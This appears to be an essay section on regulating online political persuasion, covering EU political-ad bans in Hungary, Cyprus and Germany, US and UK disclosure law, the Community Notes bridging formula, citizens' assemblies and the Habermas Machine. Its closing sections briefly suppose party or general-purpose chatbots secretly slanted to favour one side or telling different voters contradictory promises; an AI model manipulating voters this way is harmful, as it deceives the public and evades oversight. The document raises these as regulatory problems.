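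Even a small budget could therefore buy a huge audience. By late March the group had launched 183 political advertisements for at least €200,000, according to Liberties. Meta removed many of them but did not stop the group from buying more, and the group often resubmitted rejected advertisements with minor changes. Its spending was small compared with what the government side had spent before the bans. However, Meta publishes spending only for advertisements it has recognised as political, and it recognised 45 of the 1,257 advertisements that three pages promoting the justice minister ran.

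Hungary also had no body to enforce the EU regulation during the campaign. When a media watchdog asked the justice ministry which body was responsible, the ministry replied that it had no data on the matter.

*EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes how two researchers studied Cyprus's May 2026 election by searching the platforms' libraries for the names of all 753 candidates and their parties. They found at least 2,457 political advertisements on Meta's platforms and 887 on TikTok, which has banned political advertising since 2019. Many came from candidates' official accounts, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Meta removed fewer than 1 per cent of the advertisements while they were running, but 687 takedown notices appeared in the 30 hours after the researchers met the company.

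The researchers found only one advertiser breaking Google's ban, with 15 advertisements. Google checked the advertiser's identity, while Meta asked buyers whether an advertisement was political and then judged its content. Meta could have blocked known candidates' accounts, so its failures in Cyprus are weak evidence that a ban cannot be enforced. Anonymous groups are harder to block, and MEDDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* identified five such operations with more than 450 advertisements in total.

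### Who lost their audience?

Opponents of political advertising bans often argue that the bans protect incumbents, who get free news coverage. Challengers and small parties may depend more on advertising. The Dutch party Denk, which mostly represents minority communities, used to target ads at people interested in Arabic pop music, Turkish television dramas and couscous. Bloomberg's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025) quotes Denk's head of communications as saying that Meta had created "an online level playing field" that was now gone.

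In Hungary, however, the incumbent, Fidesz, lost more from the ban because it had far more money to spend. Fact-checkers at the Hungarian outlet Lakmusz think the ban was good for the campaign overall because it disrupted the government's propaganda. Fidesz lost the election after 16 years in power, but it was more than ten points behind in the polls before the campaign began, so the result does not show that the ban caused its defeat.

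In Germany, mainstream parties spent the most on online political advertising. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) calculates that the far-right AfD accounted for 2.75 per cent of spending on the major platforms before the 2025 federal election. The Greens spent about ten times as much, and the two largest mainstream parties about five times as much each. Who Targets Me, which tracks political advertising, argues that the ban therefore probably helped the AfD in the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt. But the argument rests on spending, which is not proportional to votes won, and experiments have found that online advertising has small effects.

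In all these cases, a ban hurts whoever relied most on advertising, which is a simpler rule than "bans favour incumbents". Parties then depend more on unpaid posts, whose success depends on the platform's ranking and the party's existing followers. These posts are also poorly targeted. Who Targets Me's *Meta and Google’s Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* predicts that voters in Perpignan will see posts by local politicians in Paris, because platforms have little reason to rank posts by constituency.

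Campaigns have also turned to influencers. Liberties describes how pro-government influencers travelled with Hungary's prime minister to a European summit in December 2025 and posted about it often. If a party pays an influencer directly and the post spreads without paid promotion, it won't appear in the platform's ad library because the platform hasn't sold an ad. Liberties also expects most influencers to be left out of the EU repository because they count as small businesses. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Arning proposes a separate repository for paid influencer content.

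There is good evidence that campaigns moved some of their effort into these less visible forms, but nobody has measured how much persuasion moved with it. The change in 2026 could be smaller than it looks, because Hungarian parties already used influencers before the ban and researchers may be looking harder now that advertisements are scarce. There is stronger evidence that outsiders can see less. When Google removes an advertisement for breaking its ban, it also deletes the advertisement from its public record, so observers can't check what it said unless they saved a copy.

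### Rules in the United States and Britain

American law concentrates on disclosing who pays for political advertisements. Since March 2023, federal rules have required paid political advertisements on other people's websites and apps to show who paid for them, much like television commercials. No federal law requires platforms to keep a public library of political advertisements. The Honest Ads Act, first introduced in 2017, would have required large platforms to keep records of political advertisements from anyone who spent more than $500, but Congress did not pass it. The Banning Microtargeted Political Ads Act, which Representative Anna Eshoo introduced in 2020, also failed. It would have stopped platforms from using personal data to target political advertisements, but would still have let them target broad places such as a congressional district.

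A ban on targeting would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects political speech. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' independent election spending but upheld disclosure rules by eight votes to one. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to target their marketing. A campaign could argue that its use of voter data deserves at least as much protection. Courts can also block disclosure rules, as a federal appeals court did in 2019 when it stopped Maryland from making newspapers publish details of the political advertisements on their websites.

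American platforms therefore set many of the rules themselves. In 2020 Google stopped letting campaigns use voter lists to target election advertisements, while Meta continued to allow it. Campaigns & Elections' *Digital Political Ads Archives* lists a report that Meta was freezing political advertisements before the 2026 midterms. In earlier elections, Meta had blocked new political advertisements in the final week but let existing ones continue. Blocking new advertisements prevents a last-minute attack that nobody has time to answer, but it can also prevent a reply to an attack that started the week before.

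Since November 2023, Britain's Elections Act 2022 has required online political advertisements to carry an imprint with the name and address of whoever is responsible for them. Parties and candidates must also put one on some unpaid posts. The act did not restrict targeting or create a public library of advertisements, so British voters can find out who sent a message more easily than they can find out what the sender told other people.

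### Posts and notes that both sides approve

One proposed remedy for division, which researchers call bridging, is to rank posts by whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of them. X uses a version of bridging for Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes.

Wojcik and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the system. Software predicts the rating that a person will give a note:

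rating = μ + u + n + (p × q)

Here μ is the average rating over all notes, u is how generous the rater tends to be, and n is the note's general helpfulness. The software also gives the rater a position p and the note a position q on a scale that it derives from who tends to agree with whom. In practice, this scale largely follows the left–right divide. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. Under the basic rule, X shows a note only if n is at least 0.40.

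Suppose raters give 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, and the average rating is 0.4. There are 90 raters on the left (p = −1) and 10 on the right (p = 1), all equally generous (u = 0).

| | Left | Right | Average of all 100 raters | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Note B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Note A has more support overall, but the formula attributes most of it to politics (q = −0.5), which leaves an n of only 0.10, so X would show Note B. A party could not get its own notes published just by recruiting more raters than its opponents.

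Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied about 40,000 posts on X. They estimate that people reposted a misleading post about 46 per cent less after a note appeared on it. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was little more than a tenth, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

De and colleagues (2024) report in *Supernotes* that 91 per cent of posts for which someone had proposed a note ended up with none, because no note won enough support across the political divide. The main objection to the method is therefore that it does least about the most divisive claims. To address this, De and colleagues used a language model to combine existing notes into many new versions, and a second model to pick the one that people with different views were most likely to find helpful. Participants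 preferred the chosen version to the best existing note 75 per cent of the time.

A platform could rank its whole feed by cross-party approval, an approach known as bridging. The feed would probably show fewer insults, and Piccardi and colleagues found that moving hostile posts down the feed made people slightly warmer towards the other party. But bridging might also push down complaints that the majority does not yet want to hear. The term "sexual harassment" might have spread much more slowly if American feminists had needed men's approval before anyone saw it. Bridging is easier to defend for checking facts, or for ranking part of a feed, than for ranking every post.

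### Citizens' assemblies and AI mediators

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot to hear evidence and discuss an issue. Its members get the same information and can answer each other, so it comes closer to Habermas's ideal than any feed does. Ireland set one up in 2016 with 99 citizens and a judge as chair. After several weekends discussing abortion, 64 per cent of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban.

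One objection is that millions of people can't talk to each other the way 99 can. Supporters reply that an assembly can give everyone else a topic and a tested set of arguments. The Irish result is encouraging, but opinion had been changing for years, so the similar percentages do not show that the assembly persuaded the country. Another Irish assembly recommended changes to the constitution's provisions on the family and on women's role in the home. In 2024, voters rejected the government's versions by 68 and 74 per cent respectively. The government had changed the assembly's wording, and most voters had not taken part in the discussions that led to the proposals.

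AI might let many more people take part in democratic deliberation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes tests of an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question. A language model drafted several statements that might represent the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system picked the statement with the best predicted support, members criticised it, and the language model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

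This system gives everyone in the group the same text, and they know that the others have it, whereas a chatbot argues with each person alone. But the members write to the machine rather than to each other, so they get little practice in answering an opponent. Whoever runs the model could also favour one side in the drafts. Members have some protection because they can criticise or reject a draft, but they never see arguments that the model left out. A human moderator could use the statement to start a conversation among the members.

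### Messages written for one person by a chatbot

Suppose a party's chatbot discusses the hospital closure with 10,000 voters. The EU's definition of political advertising probably covers these conversations, because it includes messages sent by any means and a party's in-house activities. If so, the consent rule may apply to them better than the other remedies do. The party would need a voter's explicit consent before using her personal data to choose what the chatbot said to her. Even with her consent, it could not build a profile of her political opinions from her earlier answers. Regulators have not yet settled how these rules apply to conversations, and enforcing them would require access to the party's records.

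The regulation is less likely to cover a general-purpose chatbot that answers a voter's question, because no party has paid for the answer. If the chatbot's owner secretly instructed it to favour one side, a regulator might argue that this was political advertising, but would first have to discover the instruction. The European Commission is revising its election guidelines for the largest platforms and search engines, with a focus on generative AI. The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026) reports that a consultation on the draft ran until 23 November.

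Labelling bots does a little to keep political persuasion in public view. Since 2019, California has banned people from using a bot to influence a vote while misleading voters about whether it is a bot. But a voter who knows she is talking to a bot still doesn't know what messages it sends her neighbour. Community Notes can't correct those messages, because other users never see them.

An ad library for chatbots would have to hold something other than finished advertisements, so a party could publish its chatbot's instructions, the material the chatbot may use and the claims it makes most often. Researchers could then test the chatbot from accounts with different profiles. However, the instructions would not reveal a slant introduced by the company that trained the model.

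Publishing the conversations themselves would allow a fuller check, but a voter who asks about the hospital may mention her own illness. Removing her name might not protect her in a small town. Voters could instead choose to share their conversations with researchers or reporters, much as British broadcasters asked their audiences in 2019 to send in targeted advertisements. The volunteers would not be typical, but two conversations would be enough to show that the party had promised one voter to keep the hospital open and another to close it.
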